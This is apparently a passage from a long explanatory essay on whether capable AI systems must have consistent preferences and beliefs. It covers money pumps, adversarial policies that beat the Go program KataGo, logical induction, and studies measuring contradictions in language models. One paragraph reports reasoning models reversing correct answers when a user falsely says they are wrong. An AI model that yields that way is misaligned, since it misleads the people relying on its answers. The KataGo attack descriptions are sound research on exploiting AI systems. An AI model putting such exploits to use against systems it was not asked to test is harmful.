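The last section used the same freedom to defend the guest with cyclic preferences among drinks. Ignoring it can make a sensible person look foolish. In Grace's example, someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris.

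The forum post *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...* gives a similar example from chess. If a program's utility function can be a list of the move it makes in every position, the chess computer Deep Blue maximises utility just as well as Stockfish, a modern chess program. The post suggests counting only utility functions that don't change with the time or with tiny changes in the situation. Bales also thinks the theory needs some restriction. He suggests looking at how developers train current systems for evidence of what future systems will want, or assuming that future systems will have fairly simple utility functions. But the prediction then depends on knowing something about the system's goals, and the argument was attractive because it seemed to need no such knowledge.

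The first of Grace's two replies to Shah is that consistency can be informative without ruling out any behaviour. It may make some behaviour more likely and some less, and a forecast needs only probabilities.

Her second reply is that even if an agent's behaviour could be consistent, it may still conflict with the agent's actual preferences. Suppose an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a worse membership than the $5 one. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing to offers. But if it actually wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

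Grace also argues that an inconsistent creature would probably become consistent in a way that stays close to its existing preferences. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one. It could become consistent by valuing each red ball at exactly 12 blue ones, or by developing a desire for one precise sequence of trades. The first seems much more likely because it is closer to where the creature started. Once consistent, the creature would also waste less and so pursue its aims more effectively, whereas an inconsistent one is like two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other, covering less distance than either would alone.

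These replies answer the claim that consistency predicts nothing, but they apply mainly to systems that have something like preferences inside them. If a system only tends to act in certain ways, it may have no internal conflict to resolve, and any pressure to become consistent would have to come from its makers or competitors. Grace also says nobody knows how strong the pressure is. It hasn't made people consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, though computers have sometimes done quickly what took people that long. Later sections cover measurements of whether language models become more consistent as they become more capable.

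### Who would run the pump?

Gustafsson's argument in the last section was about what is rational, so he could ignore whether anyone ever meets a money pump. That question matters for predictions about machines because, as Bales points out, an agent gains nothing from being immune to a purely hypothetical pump. A real one needs an adversary who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade.

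Such an adversary also has easier methods. People usually exploit each other by lying, making threats or knowing more about what they are trading, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent from any of these. Bales therefore thinks it might be better to work on, for example, improving a system's understanding of financial markets than on making its preferences consistent.

Some inconsistencies waste resources even without an adversary. Omohundro's traveller wastes fuel driving between the three cities even if nobody sells her anything. Grace describes a company with three chief executives who take turns in charge and disagree about everything. The company expands into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next, although none of the three is trying to thwart the others.

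Violations of independence are much less likely than simple preference cycles to lose an agent money in ordinary life. Buchak's cautious agent loses money only if a trader arranges a special series of offers for her. A machine under pressure to avoid waste might therefore stop having such cycles but keep making the Allais choices.

Consistency also has drawbacks. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world soon exceeds what any computer can do, so a machine has to use a coarser description or an approximation. Giving up a preference to become consistent can be a drawback too. Bales considers an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor consistent, the system has to drop one of these preferences, and the successor may end up preferring A to C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which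 the original system would consider a change for the worse.

Suppose a purchasing system makes a million decisions a year, and an inconsistency in its preferences costs it $2 in one of every 100,000 decisions. It loses $20 a year. If checking for the problem costs a hundredth of a cent per decision, the checks cost $100 a year, so it makes sense to leave the inconsistency alone.

But a supplier who discovers the inconsistency and can trigger it at will could take $2,000 over 1,000 trades. So an inconsistency that is too rare to be worth fixing in ordinary use can become expensive once someone looks for it.

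Bales thinks a weaker form of the coherence argument may still hold. The pressure to avoid losses may bring AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them.

### Superhuman Go programs with simple flaws

The board game Go is a test of whether great skill removes flaws that an opponent could exploit. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Self-play should be good at removing flaws, because a weakness that either side could exploit would lose games during training.

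Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers could test how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but they couldn't see inside it. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

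Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, which found a better one. It lured KataGo into leaving a large ring of its own stones open to capture. This attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to possible positions before each move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% when the search made 10 million visits. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

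The attackers are weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat them. The ring strategy also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo plays to win but loses to the attacker because it misjudges whether its stones are safe, so these results don't show that its preferences are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues call the results non-transitive because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and amateurs beat the attacker. This cycle of who beats whom can occur without anyone having cyclic preferences. But the results do count against inferring from a system's extreme capability that nobody can reliably exploit it, and the coherence argument needs a similar inference.

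Knowing about the flaw wasn't enough to fix it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun to use, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions that contained the ring. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against it, the attacker won 92% of games. The extra training took 8% as much computing power as the defence.

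The second defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat every earlier attacker in most games, but it remained vulnerable to new ones:

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
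| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring around a small group of stones | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The defences helped at high levels of search, where the new attackers won less often than the original attacker had against an undefended KataGo. The defences also increased the compute needed for some attacks. But people can easily handle all these variations of the ring, and KataGo didn't learn a general way to do so from its training examples.

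The third defence was to replace KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a design first developed for images. The new program reached professional level but was also vulnerable to the ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is self-play. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strengths and habits may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes. Omohundro saw the same limit in markets, which remove only the flaws that competitors are currently exploiting.

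A defender of the coherence argument can reply that KataGo can't study its own losses, work out what went wrong and rewrite its network, so it resembles the fixed algorithms that Arbital treats as an exception. This is fair, but the prediction then depends on how well future systems can repair themselves. People who knew exactly what KataGo's flaw was tried several times to remove it, and new attackers defeated each attempt using much less computing power than the defences had used.

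The poker program that Parkes mentioned shows that a machine can play with almost no exploitable flaws if the game is small enough to solve. Go has about 10^172 possible states, far too many to solve it in the same way, and most situations in which people might want to use an AI system don't have fixed rules.

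## Can a machine avoid contradicting itself?

KataGo lost because it misjudged the board, not because its preferences conflicted. A machine's judgements can also conflict, though this seems the easiest kind of inconsistency for a computer to avoid, because it keeps everything it stores and could compare each new statement with all the old ones.

But comparing statements two at a time isn't enough. The woman in the first section who expected to collect a prescription on a Sunday afternoon had three beliefs. Any two of them could be true together, but all three could not. To be sure it is consistent, a reasoner has to consider all its beliefs at once, and the work this takes grows very quickly with the number of beliefs.

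### How much work is a consistency check?

The most direct way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the propositions involved. The set is consistent if at least one row makes all the beliefs true. Each extra independent proposition doubles the number of rows, so ten propositions need 1,024. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave the example of 138 independent propositions, whose table has 2^138 rows, or about 3.5 × 10^41. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the universe has existed.

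People have far more than 138 beliefs, so nobody has checked all of theirs this way. Cherniak (1983) objected that almost all philosophers idealise a person's memory, and he proposed a theory of minimal rationality instead of an ideal one. On this view, a rational person removes some of her inconsistencies but needn't find them all. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (Parikh, 2007) describes a related problem in the formal logic of knowledge, which implies that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows all the theorems that follow from them.

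Truth tables are slow, and there might be a faster method. Computer scientists use the name satisfiability for the problem of deciding whether any way of making the propositions true or false makes every belief in the set true. It's easy to check a proposed answer but hard to find one. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved, in effect, that satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but the question is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

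NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Many practical problems have structure that programs can exploit, and modern programs often solve problems with many thousands of propositions. A machine can therefore check far more beliefs for consistency than a person can, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it will finish in a reasonable time on every set of beliefs.

There is no general method, fast or slow, for checking the consistency of beliefs that use "all" and "some", which logicians express in first-order logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this in 1936. For any computer program, one can write a set of sentences that describe how it runs and add the sentence "this program never stops". The resulting set is consistent exactly when the program never stops. A general test for consistency would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm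 can do this. A computer can search for a contradiction and will eventually find one if it exists, but if there is none, the search may never end.

### Does Gödel's theorem give people an advantage?

According to Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal theory T can't prove its own consistency if it includes a modest amount of arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. Specifically, T can't prove Con(T), the arithmetical sentence expressing that no proof in T ends in a contradiction.

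The theorem allows a proof of Con(T) in a different theory. Standard set theory, for example, proves that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, though it can't prove its own consistency. A proof of Con(T) inside T wouldn't be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's work to argue that no machine can match a human mind, and so minds aren't machines. For any consistent machine that proves arithmetical statements, there is a true statement it can't prove but a person can see is true.

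The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already given, is that the person has proved only that the statement is true if the machine's theory is consistent. The machine can prove this too. To conclude that the statement is true, the person has to know that the theory is consistent. She may have good reason to think so if the theory is simple, but a program that could prove everything a mathematician can might be far too complicated for her to tell.

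People's sense of what is consistent is also unreliable. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years basing arithmetic on axioms he believed were consistent, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that they led to a contradiction. Lucas replied to this kind of point that people correct contradictions when they notice them. However, a machine could do the same. Gödel's theorem places the same limit on what a person or a machine can prove from a fixed set of axioms.

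### The preface paradox

Sometimes a careful person seems right to hold beliefs that can't all be true. The philosopher David Makinson described the best-known case in 1965. Suppose a historian publishes a book that makes 300 claims, and she has checked and believes each one. In the preface, she admits that the book must still contain some mistakes. The admission and the 300 claims can't all be true, yet she has good reason to believe each of them. If each claim has an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

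She could become consistent by withdrawing the admission, but she would then be claiming that her book has no mistakes. She could give up a claim instead, but she doesn't know which one is wrong. Her probabilities, 99% for each claim and 95% for at least one mistake, are consistent. Her beliefs conflict only if she simply believes everything she considers very probable. Some philosophers conclude that rational beliefs don't all have to be consistent with one another. Others say that she believes only that each claim is very likely.

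The paradox makes perfect consistency a questionable goal for a machine, though it doesn't justify believing both a claim and its negation, which can't both be probable. A system that makes a million statements with 99.9% reliability will be wrong about 1,000 times, and it should admit this if a user asks. But that admission and the million statements can't all be true, so a system trained never to be inconsistent would have to deny its mistakes or say much less.

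Consistent probabilities may be a better goal. They leave room for doubt, and an agent that lacks them is vulnerable to a Dutch book. But the laws of probability are also too strict. If A implies B, they require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since a mathematical truth follows from anything, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as certain of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

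### Becoming consistent gradually

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from this example and proposes a standard for a reasoner that is still working out what follows from what. The reasoner gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process proves theorems one after another.

The standard treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy or sell shares at its own prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if her possible losses are limited but her possible gains are not. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it with trades calculated in polynomial time, the same sense of "fast" as before. This is a weaker form of the rule against Dutch books, since it protects only against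 schemes that a trader could find with limited computing power.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on the tenth day, she has risked at most $5. From then on, every share she buys for 50 cents is worth $1, so her profit grows without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 50 cents. It also can't keep pricing a statement and its double negation differently, because a trader could buy shares in the statement and sell shares in its double negation whenever the statement was cheaper.

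Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the standard. Each day, the program combines a growing number of possible traders into one firm, giving each a limited budget. It then searches for prices at which the firm would make at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, however the statements turned out. The firm's total profit therefore stays below $1. If any single trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too, so no trader can.

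The program also has to deal with statements about its own prices, such as "this statement is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". If a trader bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any price from 50 cents up, no price would balance her trades. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring traders to adjust their orders smoothly as the price changes, so a trader who switches from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

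A logical inductor's probabilities eventually settle on values that are perfectly consistent. Theorems get a probability of 1, statements that the theory refutes get 0, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive statements is true equals the sum of their probabilities. The inductor also learns many patterns before any proof appears. For example, if there is no quick way to predict the distant digits of π, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

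For any given proof length, a logical inductor learns to be nearly certain that its theory yields no contradiction within that length. But by the second incompleteness theorem, if the theory is consistent, it can't prove that it contains no contradiction at all, and the probability the inductor assigns to that claim settles below 1.

This takes an enormous amount of computation, and nobody can calculate how long the prices will take to become nearly consistent. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price would always be within that margin of $1. We could then test whether a statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking its price against smaller and smaller margins. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem, while the price of any other statement would settle below $1 and eventually be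 outside a margin after the calculated day. This would decide which statements are theorems, which no program can do for a theory with enough arithmetic.

A reasoner that is consistent in the limit can also make serious mistakes at any given time. It could be certain that a program outputs 0 and equally certain that it outputs 1, as long as it corrected this once it had run the program. Logical inductors learn to avoid such conflicts over time, but with poor guarantees about how soon. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) developed a theory for agents that must repeatedly make decisions, such as bets on digits of π, without being able to work out everything that would help.

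### Finding contradictions without knowing the answer

No practical machine can be perfectly consistent, so the question is how often real ones contradict themselves. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that a tester can often detect contradictions without knowing the right answers. If a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup but less than a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of those forecasts was wrong.

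Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They changed positions in ways that shouldn't affect the rating, such as rotating a board with no pawns, where direction doesn't matter, or playing the only legal move. The table shows how often the rating changed by more than a given amount:

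| Change to the position | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but some matter. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that reduced that chance to zero. When the program searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large failures in positions designed to provoke them as in positions chosen at random. As with KataGo, an opponent who looks for flaws finds many more than ordinary play would reveal.

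Language models did much worse. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events, using questions whose answers constrain one another. They also tried telling the models to work out the opposite question and answer both together. The table shows how often the answers departed from consistency by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Requirement | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, also answering the opposite question |
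|---|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Totals and records change only in the possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Both ways of calculating the chance of two events agree | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The third requirement applies to quantities that can't fall over time, such as the number of people who will have climbed Everest by a given year. The fourth is Bayes' rule, under which the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B. Randomness explained less than 20% of the large differences between answers to reworded questions. The extra instruction nearly eliminated GPT-4's failures on opposite questions but didn't help with the other requirements.

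GPT-3.5-turbo was more consistent when the questions were simpler. Fluri and colleagues asked it to decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail at first but granted it when the suspect's record was worse.

People make mistakes like these too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its event could happen only if the first group's event did.

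### Making money from inconsistent forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. In their hypothetical market, a trader who moves the probability of an event from p to q makes a profit of ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't.

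Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and, in answer to a separate question, a 60% chance of not winning. A trader can move these to 44.95% and 55.05%:

| Trade | Candidate wins | Candidate doesn't win |
|---|---|---|
| Move "wins" from 50% to 44.95% | −10.65 cents | +9.62 cents |
| Move "doesn't win" from 60% to 55.05% | +11.66 cents | −8.61 cents |
| Total | about +1 cent | about +1 cent |

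She makes a cent whatever happens, and no other pair of trades guarantees her more. The sum of forecasts of 89% and 1% is also ten points off 100%, but they would give her a sure profit of about 5.7 cents, because the market penalises errors more when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%.

Paleka and colleagues counted a set of forecasts as inconsistent if the sure profit was at least one cent. They tested several models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposite questions and 56% of those on rewordings. It failed only 27% of the checks where one event implied another, but that rule is easier to satisfy by accident. On questions based on news articles, the three failure rates were 52%, 53% and 18%.

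Consistent forecasts needn't be accurate. A forecaster who says 50% to every question passes the checks on opposite questions and rewordings without knowing anything about the events. Paleka and colleagues also checked whether models followed the rule that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Models that followed this rule more closely tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 for the website questions and 0.71 for the news questions. For the check on opposite questions, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.60 in one set and −0.36 in the other.

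They also built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions, finds the trades that would exploit the answers, and adjusts its forecast accordingly. This made it more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. Fluri and colleagues' extra instruction had the same weakness.

More recent models still have trouble with opposites. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tested models that simulate people's opinions. When the models could see evidence about the claim, a Qwen model gave probabilities that added up to exactly 100% for 215 of 288 pairs of opposite claims, and a Llama model did so for 210. In every model tested, the gap between opposite claims was larger than the gap between rewordings of one claim. The word "not" can't fully explain the gaps between opposites, because they also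 appeared when both claims were worded positively, and a Gemma model was more consistent when one of the claims contained an explicit negation.

### When the conclusion sounds right

People's reasoning is also inconsistent in a way that has nothing to do with numbers. Whether an argument is valid depends only on its form, so anyone who accepts one argument and rejects another of the same form is contradicting herself about what follows from what. Consider this example:

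- All students read.
- Some people who read are professors.
- Therefore some students are professors.

The argument is invalid, because the professors who read might all be people who aren't students. Most people see this, but they are much more likely to accept the same argument with "write essays" in place of "are professors", because they already believe that some students write essays. Psychologists call this a content effect. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

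In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and language models the same new arguments. Both judged validity more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. The main cause was that both tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Arguments that were difficult for people tended to be difficult for the models too.

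They found a similar pattern in a card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. The puzzle gets much easier if the rule is that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Models also did better with realistic rules, and they generally scored higher than people, whose overall accuracy was no better than chance.

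By 2025 some models had almost no content effect in simple arguments, while others had a very large one. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models on arguments whose conclusions agreed or conflicted with common sense. The human figure in this table comes from Evans's experiment and covers only invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so it is a rough comparison:

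| Reasoner | Correct when logic and belief agree | Correct when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| People (Evans and colleagues) | not comparable | about 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Neither size nor written reasoning guarantees a good result. GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B but far less affected by believability, and Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking has a gap of 28 points even though it is a reasoning model. Still, the best models were almost perfect on a task that people find very hard. Syllogisms are short and have only a few forms, but *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence of content effects in models across a wider range of logical rules.

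### Does thinking in steps remove contradictions?

A reasoning model can detect a conflict in its work and correct it before answering. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of how models infer explanations, allows for this by counting a step as an unresolved contradiction only if a later step conflicts with it and the model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. The standard is sensible for people too, since someone who changes her mind halfway through an argument and says so hasn't contradicted herself in the end.

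A model that reasons well about individual questions may still answer two versions of the same question differently, because it usually works on each version separately. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with 350 families of logically equivalent questions. For example, a model should give the same answer to "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" Each rewording changes one logical feature, so a tester can see which feature causes a failure. The leading models in the test were less consistent than their accuracy would suggest.

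Reasoning models can also abandon correct answers. In *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave correct answers with good justifications, then often reversed them when the user said they were wrong. Changing an answer isn't always inconsistent, because a user's disagreement can be evidence of a mistake. But a denial is poor evidence against an argument that the model has just given and the user hasn't answered.

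### Why a formal proof is different

A machine can guarantee that it won't contradict itself in one area, formal proof. Every line of a formal proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. Mathematicians write such proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, which has a small core that checks every step. The check doesn't depend on whether the theorem is plausible, so an invalid step fails even if its conclusion is believable. Checking a proof is mechanical and always ends, even when finding the proof took years.

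If the axioms are consistent and the checker works properly, no two theorems it accepts can contradict each other, regardless of who wrote the proofs. A language model can produce a thousand faulty proofs and one correct one, and the checker will reject the thousand faulty ones. A mathematician therefore doesn't have to trust the model, only the axioms and the checker, which is a small program.

Free text can't be checked in the same way, because words change meaning from one sentence to the next, writers leave out premises, and there is no complete list of rules for what follows from an ordinary English sentence. Another language model can look for contradictions, but it can also make mistakes.

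A machine could translate English into a formal language so that a program can check its reasoning. In *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) tested a related approach. A model reads a set of propositions and works out how they support or conflict with one another, and a separate method then draws conclusions. They report promising results from reasoning models. But the program can't check whether the translation is faithful. If a model turns "most tenants pay on time" into "all tenants pay on time", the conclusion may be false even if every later step is valid.

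Even in mathematics, the guarantee depends on the axioms being consistent. By Gödel's theorem, if the proof assistant's axioms are consistent, they can't be used to prove their own consistency, so mathematicians trust them partly because nobody has found a contradiction in decades of use. Most of what people ask a machine, such as whether a tenant will pay next month's rent, has no proof either way.

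## Do language models have consistent preferences?

When a language model chooses between two jokes or two investments, there may be no right answer, so researchers check whether its choices are consistent with one another. Studies from 2026 found that these choices are far from random and only occasionally form cycles. But they often depend on which option comes first, and a model can put a higher price on one option but choose the other when it compares them directly. In these studies, "the model prefers A" means only that it chooses as if it preferred A.

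### Measuring a model's preferences

Researchers usually test a model's preferences with forced choices. They show the model two options labelled 1 and 2, tell it to reply with only a number, and repeat this for every pair in a set. They can also ask the same question many times and count the answers to find out how firmly the model prefers an option.

A single question can often provide the same information. A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible token before picking one. If the answer has to be "1" or "2", the probabilities of those two tokens show how often the model would give each answer. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Do large language models rank moral values?* and found that the two answers together had an average probability of at least 98% in every model they tested.

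Reading the first token treats the probability of an answer as the strength of a preference. It also captures only what the model would answer without reasoning, and as Wasson and colleagues point out, models sometimes reach different conclusions if they can elaborate first. Some companies don't reveal the probabilities, so the study had to leave out Anthropic's Claude. Counting answers works with any model, including one that reasons before it replies. But the resulting percentages are estimates, reliable only if each answer is an independent draw.

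*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the first-token method has an exact counterpart in economics, the logit model from the first section. A language model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities using the same formula. A setting called temperature controls the amount of noise. In the first section's example, an option worth one point more than the other was chosen 73% of the time. Halving the temperature from its normal value of 1 would raise this figure to 88%, and doubling the temperature would lower it to 62%.

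Within one question, a language model's scores always put the possible answers in order, but this doesn't guarantee consistent preferences. The model calculates new scores for each question, so an investment's score can change depending on which alternative it is compared with. A random utility model requires each option to keep a fixed value across questions, and only an experiment can show whether the options do.

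The scores also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Many models favour the option that comes first, so researchers show each pair in both orders. Suppose coming first adds 3 to an option's score, and the model otherwise scores bonds 1 higher than shares. If bonds come first, they lead by 4 and the model chooses them 98% of the time. If shares come first, they lead by 2 and the model chooses shares 88% of the time. Averaging bonds' lead across the two orders cancels the effect of position and leaves bonds ahead by (4 − 2) / 2 = 1. This is a good estimate of what the model would prefer if position didn't matter. But a user normally asks a question once, in one order, so the answer they get can still depend on which option came first.

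### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences about bad behaviour, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and asked which was morally worse. Each sentence described a violation of one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They analysed the two orders of the sentences separately.

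The researchers used six groups of seven sentences, from the most severe to the mildest, and showed each of five models all 21 pairs from each group in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in total. The models answered with reasoning switched off.

Wasson and colleagues checked each set in three ways. The weak test from the first section asks whether there is a ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. A stricter version requires it to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time. The mixture test asks whether the model could be drawing a complete ranking at random for each answer. The table shows how many of the 12 sets passed:

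| Model | One ranking, at least 50% on every pair | One ranking, at least 90% on every pair | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models (out of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

These results look poor partly because even the weak test is demanding for a set this large. Seven sentences contain 35 groups of three, and the whole set fails if any one of them has a cycle. Wasson and colleagues list all the cycles they found, only 39 in 2,100 groups of three (about 2%). A model that answered at random would produce cycles in 25% of the groups and put all seven sentences in a consistent order only about once in 400 attempts. The models' choices are therefore much closer to a ranking than to chance.

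The mixture test is also strict because first-token probabilities have no sampling error, so a set fails even if it departs only slightly from what a mixture allows. An experiment on people has to allow for chance, which makes the test easier to pass. The design follows an experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues that found people's moral judgements to be transitive. Because the test was easier for people to pass, the two results don't show that people are more consistent than models.

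Reversing the order of the sentences changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases (five models, each given six groups of sentences). In two of the other four cases, both from GPT-5.2, the ranking stayed the same. In the remaining two, the model produced the same cycle both times. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both failed to rank the same three people: a staff member who interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product.

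Some of the 26 changes were small. In one group, GPT-5.2 only swapped two neighbouring principles. But in another, Grok rated a driver who swerves to hit a squirrel as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other. In that second order, the worst was a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman, and the least bad was a morgue employee who eats pizza off a dead body. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the first. A complete reversal would mean that Grok had given the same number for every pair, whichever sentence it referred to.

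People's moral judgements also shift with the order of presentation. Wasson and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether the effect is larger in models.

Averaging hides most of these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, every model except Llama passed both the weak test and the mixture test. Their four average rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. Yet none of Gemini's 12 separate sets had passed the mixture test. The average rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok don't match any of the rankings from their separate sets. GPT-5.2's average ranking matches the ranking from one group of sentences, in both orders.

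An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so averaging can make a model pass that test but never make it fail. Averaging can have either effect on the weak test. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 90% in one set of questions, but 20%, 90% and 0% in another. Each set fits a ranking, A-B-C in the first and B-C-A in the second. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, which form a cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A.

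### Choosing investments

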